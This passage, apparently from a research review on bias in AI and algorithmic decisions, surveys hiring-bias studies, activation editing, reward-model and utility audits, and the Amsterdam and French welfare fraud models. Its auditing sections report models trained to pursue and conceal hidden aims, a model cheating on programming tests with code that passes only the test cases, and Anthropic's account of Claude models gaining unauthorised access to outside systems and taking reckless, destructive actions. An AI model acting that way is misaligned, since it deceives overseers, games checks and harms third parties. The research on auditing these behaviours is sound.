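The favoured group can also depend on what the employer asks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models 2,484 CVs, each in versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, and asked for a salary estimate. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

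Gerszberg and colleagues found the same pattern in older models, most of which were more willing to hire women but offered them less money. A company that checked only interview rates would conclude that these models favoured women.

Evidence from other countries gives further reason not to assume that the direction of bias is fixed. In Tan and colleagues' Singaporean test, models favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of a Japanese setting, reports that higher scores for women are widespread but notes that the wording of a job advertisement may change the direction.

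### Moving activations to a neutral point

Since instructions and written reasons were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to change what the model could use. One can treat a model's activations at any moment as the coordinates of a point in space. Concepts such as gender often correspond roughly to a direction in that space. The method they used, affine concept editing, has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
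2. Subtract one average from the other, scale each coordinate by how much it normally varies, and adjust the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = (r₁·u + r₂·u)/2. The product r₁·u measures how far r₁ lies along u.
4. Whenever the model reads a new application, replace its activations v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Two coordinates are enough to show how the edit works, though a real model has thousands. Suppose u = (1, 0) and the group averages lie at 3 and 1 along it, so the midpoint is b = 2. An applicant from the first group produces the activations (3.4, 5). This is 1.4 past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.4 from the first coordinate and gives (2, 5). An otherwise identical applicant from the second group, at (1.2, 5), also ends up at (2, 5). The second coordinate, which might track work experience, doesn't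 change. Since the two applicants now have the same activations, the rest of the model processes them identically.

Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the applicants identical. But (0, 5) is further from the values the model normally works with, so zeroing can severely disrupt the model. In early trials, it badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, whose activations are unusually large.

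Karvonen and Marks derived the race and gender directions from invented scenarios, then applied the edit in every layer of four open models as the models processed real CVs. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on the anonymous CVs that mentioned a college, which suggests the models had been responding to race rather than to the colleges' prestige.

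Most of the models lost little ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In situations where the models were already unbiased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is one of the strongest results in favour of interpretability, because knowledge of a model's internals led directly to more equal decisions. However, the researchers found the bias by comparing decisions on paired CVs, not by examining the model's internals, and they needed the same comparison to check that the repair had worked. The test also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders.

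### Edits that did not carry over

An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, was less successful. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, invented profiles of university and job applicants in which only the name suggested race. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants. Telling Gemma not to discriminate because discrimination was illegal and unethical raised its admissions bias score from 13.5 to 23.1, on a scale from 0 to 50.

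Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together track race. Copying one applicant's values along these directions to another applicant should affect the decision as swapping their names would. Replacing everyone's values in the subspace with the average reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. Averaging in the subspace they found using admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but it could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright.

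Karvonen and Marks's edit may have transferred better because they used larger models, changed every layer, or took their directions from more varied text. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations, so a company cannot safely assume that an edit that works on one model and prompt will work on another.

Other researchers have tried pruning, which sets selected parts of a network to zero. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that mattered a great deal when a prompt contained a name associated with Black people but not when it contained one associated with white people. Pruning these neurons brought the average bias close to zero in the kind of situation used to find them. But pruning neurons found using financial decisions removed only about 40% of the bias in commercial transactions, such as advice on what to pay for an item.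 Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stores racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in forms specific to each situation.

Pruning can also make bias worse. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, removed at most 40 neurons from a small Llama model. The model kept 99.5% of its performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but bias rose in some tests and fell in others. Their method ranked neurons by how strongly they reacted to a change of group and ignored whether each one pushed answers towards or away from a stereotype. Suppose one neuron pushes an answer 3 units towards a stereotype and another pushes it 2 units away, for a net push of 1 towards it. Removing only the second raises the net push to 3.

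Steering, which adds a direction to the activations instead of neutralising one, has its own problems. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, used it to make a small Gemma model rewrite sexist sentences, and sorted all 47 outputs by what had gone wrong. In 25 of them the rewrite strayed too far from the original, and in five it kept the prejudice. For example, the model changed "Boys are careless" into a claim that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility, which treats genders equally but is not what the developers wanted. Rewriting sentences is a different task from screening CVs, so these failures only suggest what could go wrong if steering were used there.

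### Information that a linear edit leaves behind

Affine editing removes the difference between two groups' averages along one direction, but groups can differ in other ways. Suppose that on some coordinate, half of group A has the value −1 and half has +1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both groups average 0, so there is no difference in averages to remove, but checking whether each applicant's value is close to 0 would still reveal every applicant's group.

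In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) designed a method for such cases. One network converts the activations into a new version, and a second learns to rebuild the original activations from that version and the person's group. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any statistical link between the new version and the group. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and no link remains, the new version contains no information about the group and keeps all the other information.

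The proof assumes that the other information is independent of the group, which is rarely true of a CV. If the languages a person speaks are related to their ethnicity, no method can keep all the information about languages and also remove all the information about ethnicity. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, and in a simulation they found that small departures from independence did little harm. Training also does not guarantee that a real network reaches the perfect state in the proof. In one of their main tests, which predicted professions from short biographies, the method removed more information about gender than earlier methods did for the same loss of accuracy.

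The leftover information matters only if the model uses it. Only small gaps remained in Karvonen and Marks's tests, which suggests that their models relied mostly on the information the linear edit removed. If developers later retrain a model for hiring, it could learn to use the rest.

### Whether a fair model should be blind to group

Paired tests and activation edits are both based on the idea that changing an applicant's apparent group should never change the decision. This is hard to dispute for the janitor's loan application, since his race had no bearing on whether the stated income was plausible. But the standard has several weaknesses as a complete account of fairness.

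A model can score as unbiased by treating every applicant badly. In one prompt, Nguyen and Tan told Gemma that affirmative action should have no bearing on its decision. Gemma then rejected every applicant, which gave it a perfect bias score of zero.

Blinding models to race and gender is also difficult. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models told to ignore race and gender with the same models when they weren't given that information. The instructions mostly reduced bias, but they moved the answers further from those the models gave without the information, and often changed how readily the models said yes. Deleting names and pronouns from the CV is more direct, but Tan and colleagues found that models could still infer ethnicity from the languages listed and used hobbies and activities to infer gender.

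A model that ignores applicants' group membership can still produce very unequal results. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with five years' experience, which 60% of group A and 30% of group B have. Changing an applicant's name would never change the outcome, but group B's selection rate would be half of group A's. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the job needs five years' experience and on why fewer people in group B have it. Researchers cannot answer either question by adding random names to CVs, because this breaks the real connections between people's groups and their careers. *PopResume* (2026) provides a set of CVs that preserves those connections, so that researchers can trace the different routes by which group membership affects a score.

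Fairness sometimes requires knowing which group a person belongs to. Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not just identical treatment. A model that ignores disability would treat a two-year gap for medical treatment like any other gap in employment.

The models' preference for Black candidates is also hard to defend as compensation for discrimination elsewhere, because the models don't consistently favour the groups that human employers disadvantage. In the field experiments that Wang and colleagues cite, human employers gave equally qualified Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. Disabled applicants fared worst, with 41% fewer, yet the models penalised them too. The models gave their largest boost to women, who had a slight advantage of 4% with human employers. The models' preference appears when the prompt describes the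 company's culture, and their explanations never mention it, so it is not a policy that anyone chose or could defend to an applicant.

### Who can make the repair

Editing a model's activations requires access to them. Karvonen and Marks found bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could test their edit only on open models, which anyone can download and modify. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet sees only the model's text output and so cannot make this edit.

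This makes it hard to assign responsibility. Ma and colleagues argue that the law should hold companies that use a model for a particular purpose liable for its bias, because bias depends heavily on the situation and the developer cannot foresee every use. But a company that rents a closed model cannot prune or edit it, and the developer, who can, does not know which prompts and company details employers will add. Developers could offer an edited version for hiring and leave employers to test it with their own prompts. Employers could instead choose an open model and edit it themselves, but few have the skills.

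Most methods also need examples labelled by race or gender, which companies often don't have or aren't allowed to collect. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used what people wrote about themselves in online profiles. Their models predicted how helpful an answer on a question site would be, and they removed the directions in the models' activations that varied most closely with the profiles. This sometimes reduced the gaps between groups more than using labels did, but it could make the models less accurate. They still needed labels to measure the gaps.

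An owner who can neutralise a direction in a model can also add a multiple of u to the activations instead of moving them to the midpoint, which might make the model favour whichever group the owner preferred. The written reasons might well remain as bland as those for the 63 CVs, so applicants and regulators would have to compare the decisions to detect this.

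## Audits of what language models aim for and value

Researchers who swap the names on CVs know what kind of bias they are testing for, but a language model may also have picked up an aim that nobody thought to test for, such as flattering its users or promoting one country's interests. When researchers plant such aims, auditors find many but also miss many. There is little evidence on how well developers can remove an aim once they know about it. Tests of models' values show that capable models choose between outcomes quite consistently, but in one test GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

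### Planted aims

In an auditing game, researchers give a model an unwanted aim, and auditors who don't know the aim try to discover it. For one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring that guides its training, instead of doing what its developers wanted, and then to conceal this. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams found the aim. One technique from that study makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may bring out information the model has learned to withhold when it writes as an assistant.

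A human team cannot repeat an audit once it has learned the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, trained to show one of 14 behaviours. These included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and withholding information from people who might harm animals. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

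The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
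| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work on text alone. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

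Tools that read or change a model's activations were less useful. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting their behaviour, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

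Inspecting activations did help in some cases. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can label. When the agent relied on chatting with a model that was biased against regulating AI, it discovered the bias in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight when it used features about AI governance to guide its questions, although it succeeded in 15 with some text-based tools. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The features were related to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. As with the postcode line on the lender's points sheet, the evidence was visible but the agent did not recognise the fault.

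A stronger agent might do better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model. But the test was also easier than a real audit because every model had a planted behaviour. A real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find and would have to worry about false alarms. For example, when the researchers changed the models' activations to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

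The benchmark also stops once the agent has named the behaviour. Removing the behaviour would be easy here, because the researchers stored each one in a small set of added weights that they could leave out. A model that acquired an aim during ordinary training would have no separate set of weights to leave out.

### Developers' audits of their own models

Developers also audit the models they release, and newer models do not always do better. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated audit of behaviour. However, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than an Opus model on overall misaligned behaviour, and it had earlier placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

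These scores depend on what the auditors look for and how well they look. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for relevant records. The search missed some transcripts of tests in which the models had internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

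Developers may also respond to a fault by working around it instead of changing the model. When tests of Mythos 5 showed problems in some areas of child safety, Anthropic largely addressed them by changing the standing instructions in its chat app, and was still working on a training fix for future models. The new instructions protect people who use the app, but businesses that build their own products on the model may not use them.

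### Scoring every one-word reply

Another way to study a model's values is to inspect the system that helped to instil them. Many developers use a reward model, a separate network that scores answers during training. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. The usual formula turns the scores r(a) and r(b) into the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

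P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If the reward model scores answer a 2 points higher than answer b, the formula predicts that people will prefer answer a 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, so the language model may absorb the reward model's biases.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. Each model scored every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and some of these models have about 128,000 tokens while others have about 256,000. The researchers ranked all the tokens by score, so they did not have to guess in advance which words might reveal a bias.

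One reward model ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" at the top and "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes. Another gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, between fragments of computer code.

These results alone could mislead, because "blacks" is often an insult when used as a noun, and no group of people is a natural answer to the question. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with a website where 12,515 people had ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The website's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the average rank from the reward models was 6,591. Although the users were not a representative sample, the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

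The low scores may reflect avoidance more than hostility. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring replies of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in replies to questions about both the greatest and the worst thing ever. A reward model that had simply learned hostility towards Jews should have scored the word highly as an answer to the question about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of groups occur disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that people reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the names themselves. Efforts to make language models harmless may therefore discourage them from mentioning minorities at all.

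Reward models that did well on the leaderboard did not necessarily share the same values. The average correlation between two reward models' rankings of the website's items was 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation between a reward model's ranking and that of the website's users was 0.29. The users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher.

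Ranking every reply exposed a pattern that the leaderboard had not, but the researchers did not retrain the reward models to correct it, and poor documentation of the training data made the cause difficult to trace. Raising the scores of certain words would not be enough, because the same word can be appropriate in a history lesson and abusive in an insult. It is also unclear how much of the bias reaches the finished language models, which learn from whole answers and keep much of what they learned before this training.

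### Coherent preferences and unequal lives

Reward models are usually private, but anyone with access to a language model can ask it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had them answer "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. They asked each question repeatedly in both orders, because a model with no preference may always pick the same letter. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split.

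They then tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x), which represents how strongly the model favours it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that the choices are coherent, in the sense that they follow one underlying order.

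Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit language models' choices better as the models became more capable. Circular choices, where a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest models. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

Some of the coherent preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. If countries A and B have the same a, the numbers of lives that the model values equally satisfy

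N(A) / N(B) = e^[(b(B) − b(A)) / a]

With a = 1, one life in B is worth about ten in A if the two values of b differ by 2.3, and about three if they differ by half that. Modest differences in utility can therefore produce large exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and one atheist life as much as about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

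Coherence does not make these values fair, since a model that always ranked one nationality above another would pass every test for circular choices.

### Preferences that depend on the question

GPT-4o may not have had these preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison between countries but had the model answer on a scale. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when the scale had four points and no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when the scale included a neutral midpoint.

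Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held up when they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, but every version forced a choice between two options. Their checks therefore show that GPT-4o breaks ties consistently, but not that it would treat nationalities unequally if it could decline to choose.

A neutral answer does not show that a model is neutral either. The model may have learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to a question about nationality, just as hiring models gave explanations that never mentioned race. Many real decisions also have no neutral option. An aid agency with one shipment of medicine has to send it somewhere, and if a model always chose the same country when cases were tied, the effect would be discriminatory even if nobody called it a preference. The agency could avoid this by drawing lots, but only if it knew that the model rated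 the cases equal.

Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. An auditor who used only one format could report a cultural bias that would not appear with another format.

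Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test of coherence. If a model prefers a treaty banning a weapon with inspections to the same treaty without them, it should choose the treaty with inspections over any other outcome at least as often as it chooses the treaty without them. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives and checked whether a model ever chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

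When the models compared two versions directly, they recognised the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared the versions with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of the sequences of seven rates never fell. The table gives this percentage for several models, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
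| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning usually helped, but size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version. This contradicts the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. The measure is strict, though, because one small dip makes the whole sequence count as a failure. If the six steps between versions were independent, a score of 59.5% would mean about 92% of steps went the right way (0.917⁶ ≈ 0.595). The models' choices were mostly orderly, but not enough for an auditor to predict every choice from a few others.

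### Whether preferences affect behaviour

A stable preference matters more if it influences what a model does outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven newer models made coherent choices. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

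Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Adding a plea to try hard produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time, so the tasks left room for better work. The judges preferred work done for clearly harmful causes over work done for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time.

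This weakens the idea that the rankings act as general motives, but a model might write equally well for any country and still recommend sending aid to its favourite. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' donation advice matched their preferences. The rankings may therefore be a better guide to what models recommend than to how much effort they make, and their influence on recommendations is still a concern if people follow them.

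### Learned preferences or written principles

If models' values are faulty, developers need a better source for them. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue against training models to match observed human behaviour before release. They describe alignment as reducing a distance:

minimise over θ the value of ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖

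Here θ is the model's parameters and ω is the target, while f and g express θ and ω in comparable terms. In empirical alignment, ω is what people have done or chosen, as with reward models that learn from human comparisons. In prescriptive alignment, ω comes from principles set in advance, as with Constitutional AI, which trains models on written guidelines.

Rodemann and colleagues' main objection is that observed preferences come from a sample, and more data cannot correct a badly chosen sample. Suppose half of a model's future users are young, and that 80% of young people and 40% of older people prefer blunt answers. The true average is 60%. If 90% of the people who rate answers are young, the average among raters will be 76%, and adding a million raters from the same source would only make the developer more certain of the wrong figure. Rodemann and colleagues also list other errors that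 a larger sample does not remove, such as missing answers from people who refuse to take part and a tendency to pick the first option.

They also argue that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. In a study they cite, people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. A developer who learns people's preferences from such conversations has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that what people choose in the moment counts for more than what they say they value.

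Anyone can read and dispute written principles, such as a rule that all lives count equally, but they cannot inspect millions of ratings in the same way. But principles come from people too, and the few employees who draft them may represent the public less well than a large pool of raters does. Rodemann and colleagues themselves mention 2024 papers by Sorensen and colleagues and by Conitzer and colleagues, which stress that AI should serve diverse and conflicting interests. Developers probably cannot learn what those interests are without observing people or asking them.

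Mazeika and colleagues tried to make learned preferences more representative by imitating a citizens' assembly. For each question, they had a larger language model simulate six Americans with profiles from census data. They then trained a small Llama model to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on pairs of outcomes outside the training set, and its political bias shrank. The model may still have seen the individual outcomes in training, where each appeared in about 55 pairs on average. The simulated citizens also voted without deliberating. Because they were simulated, the small model learned the larger model's predictions of what Americans would choose, including any stereotypes in those predictions.

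The two approaches overlap. Developers often write guidelines for the people who compare answers, so a reward model learns from how people apply written principles. Rodemann and colleagues accept that principles can draw on observation, and they favour using observed behaviour to adjust models after release, but they object to relying on it unexamined before release.

Publishing the principles would help outsiders say what they object to, but it would not show whether the model follows them. The hiring models, for example, often discriminated despite instructions not to. To check whether a model follows a rule that all lives count equally, an auditor would have to compare its choices in cases that differ only in people's nationalities, both with and without a neutral option.

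## What happened when open or accurate systems were used

Records of systems in use show what people did once they found a fault, which tests on models cannot show. Amsterdam and France's family benefits agency both used readable models to choose whose claims to check. In both places, the main evidence of unequal treatment came from counting outcomes by group, not from reading the model. American hospitals used a score that predicted costs accurately but understated how ill Black patients were, and a kidney formula that openly included a race term for two decades. None of these records has a comparison group, so they cannot show how the same people would have fared without the system. A randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in Wisconsin did include a comparison group.

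### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers had always done. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021, in which officials using a risk-profiling algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

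Smart Check was an additive model with a readable curve for each of its 15 inputs. These included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city was also unusually open. It gave journalists the code and several versions of the model, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version. The table converts them into counts per 100 applicants, where "wrongly" means the application did not warrant investigation.

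| Per 100 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Not flagged, but warranted investigation | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Rightly not flagged | 22.6 | 39.3 |
| **Share flagged** | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| **False positive rate** | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| **Share of flags that were wrong** | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.7 times as often as Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so which group the model looks biased against depends on the measure, as the proofs about unequal base rates would predict.

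The city chose a fourth measure, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group (17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants). It wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally, and it thought the share of flags that were wrong reflected efficiency more than harm. But lowering the non-Dutch figure to 13.7% would still have left non-Dutch applicants with a higher false positive rate (34% against 26%), because only 40 of every 100 in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants.

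The first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Nobody could have seen this in the 15 curves, because none of them was for nationality or gender. The city found it by running the model on recent applications, having experts re-examine the flagged ones, and counting the mistakes by group, which it could also have done with a black box.

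Openness also let benefit recipients and their advocates influence the design. The city showed its plans to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included both groups, and the council's feedback led the designers to use fewer inputs and drop age. The council still wanted the project stopped, writing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

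### The correction that did not last

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, which it admitted its staff had labelled somewhat subjectively. If staff had been too quick to find fault with some groups, the model could have learned the same bias. The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the records, as Alcarva did with loan applications.

An example with invented numbers shows the usual form of the method. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff judged that 40 of the first group and 60 of the second warranted investigation. Reweighting makes each group count as if the figure were 50:

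| | Warranted investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 records × 1.25 = 50 | 60 records × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 records × 0.83 = 50 | 40 records × 1.25 = 50 |

The model then gains less from inputs that stand in for nationality. But the method treats a difference that prejudiced staff created the same as one that really exists.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. The city had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, in ways that testing one attribute at a time would miss.

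In internal tests Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications. In this trial the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

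The excess flags probably arose because more than half of the training records were of people who warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A cutoff of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the gender gap also reversed, and the city had not reweighted for gender.

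Some of the reversal may also have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. With error rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about 3% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His team wanted another year or so of testing.

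Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to reviewing applications, although the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, as the pilot had. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam promised a report on its staff's biases but postponed it several times.

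The pilot completed the first three of the four steps from seeing a fault to a fair decision. The city saw the fault only because it counted outcomes by group. Officials then recognised it as bias and corrected it, but the fourth step failed because the correction did not hold on new applicants. We cannot tell from the pilot whether Smart Check was fairer than the caseworkers, because it replaced their screening and so there was nothing to compare it with.

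Public descriptions of a system can also go out of date. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, lists the system as out of use. Yet the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better at choosing whom to investigate.

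### The French benefits score

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, pays 13.8 million households and gives each one a risk score every month. For years it refused to publish its model's code. In January 2026 it introduced a redesigned model and put the code online. The new model is a logistic regression, which the agency says it chose because people can read it (*Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF*, 2026). It estimates whether Cnaf has overpaid a household by more than €600 over six months. The designers left out nationality, gender, address, how often people contact the agency, and whether it has checked them before.

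The score combines two versions of the model. The first has 17 inputs and covers the months before March 2025, when the agency began filling in people's income declarations for them. The second has 11 inputs and covers the months since. By March 2027, the score will use only the second version.

Anyone can now work out how the model treats a household. Each characteristic has an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, in *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief for organisations that oppose the score, lists many of them. In the 11-input version, having a child over 19 multiplies the odds by 2.1, receiving €200 to €1,400 a month in benefits by 1.8, receiving more than €250 of that as an in-work benefit by 2.6, and going on or off minimum income support at least twice in two years by 1.8. For a household with all four, the odds rise by a factor of

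2.1 × 1.8 × 2.6 × 1.8 ≈ 17.7

If a household with none of these characteristics had a risk of 5%, this one would have a risk of about 48%.

The code does not show who these households are, so the agency's ethics committee, which includes outside experts and representatives of benefit recipients, relied on counts by group. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) gives the figures for single parents. The first row in the table is an estimate from the other rows. Since 31% of single parents had a long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all households, single parents must make up about 16% of households to account for 27% of such overpayments.

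| | Single parents' share |
|---|---|
| All households | about 16% |
| Households with a large, long-lasting overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, old model | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model before pre-filled declarations | 43% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model after pre-filled declarations | 40% |
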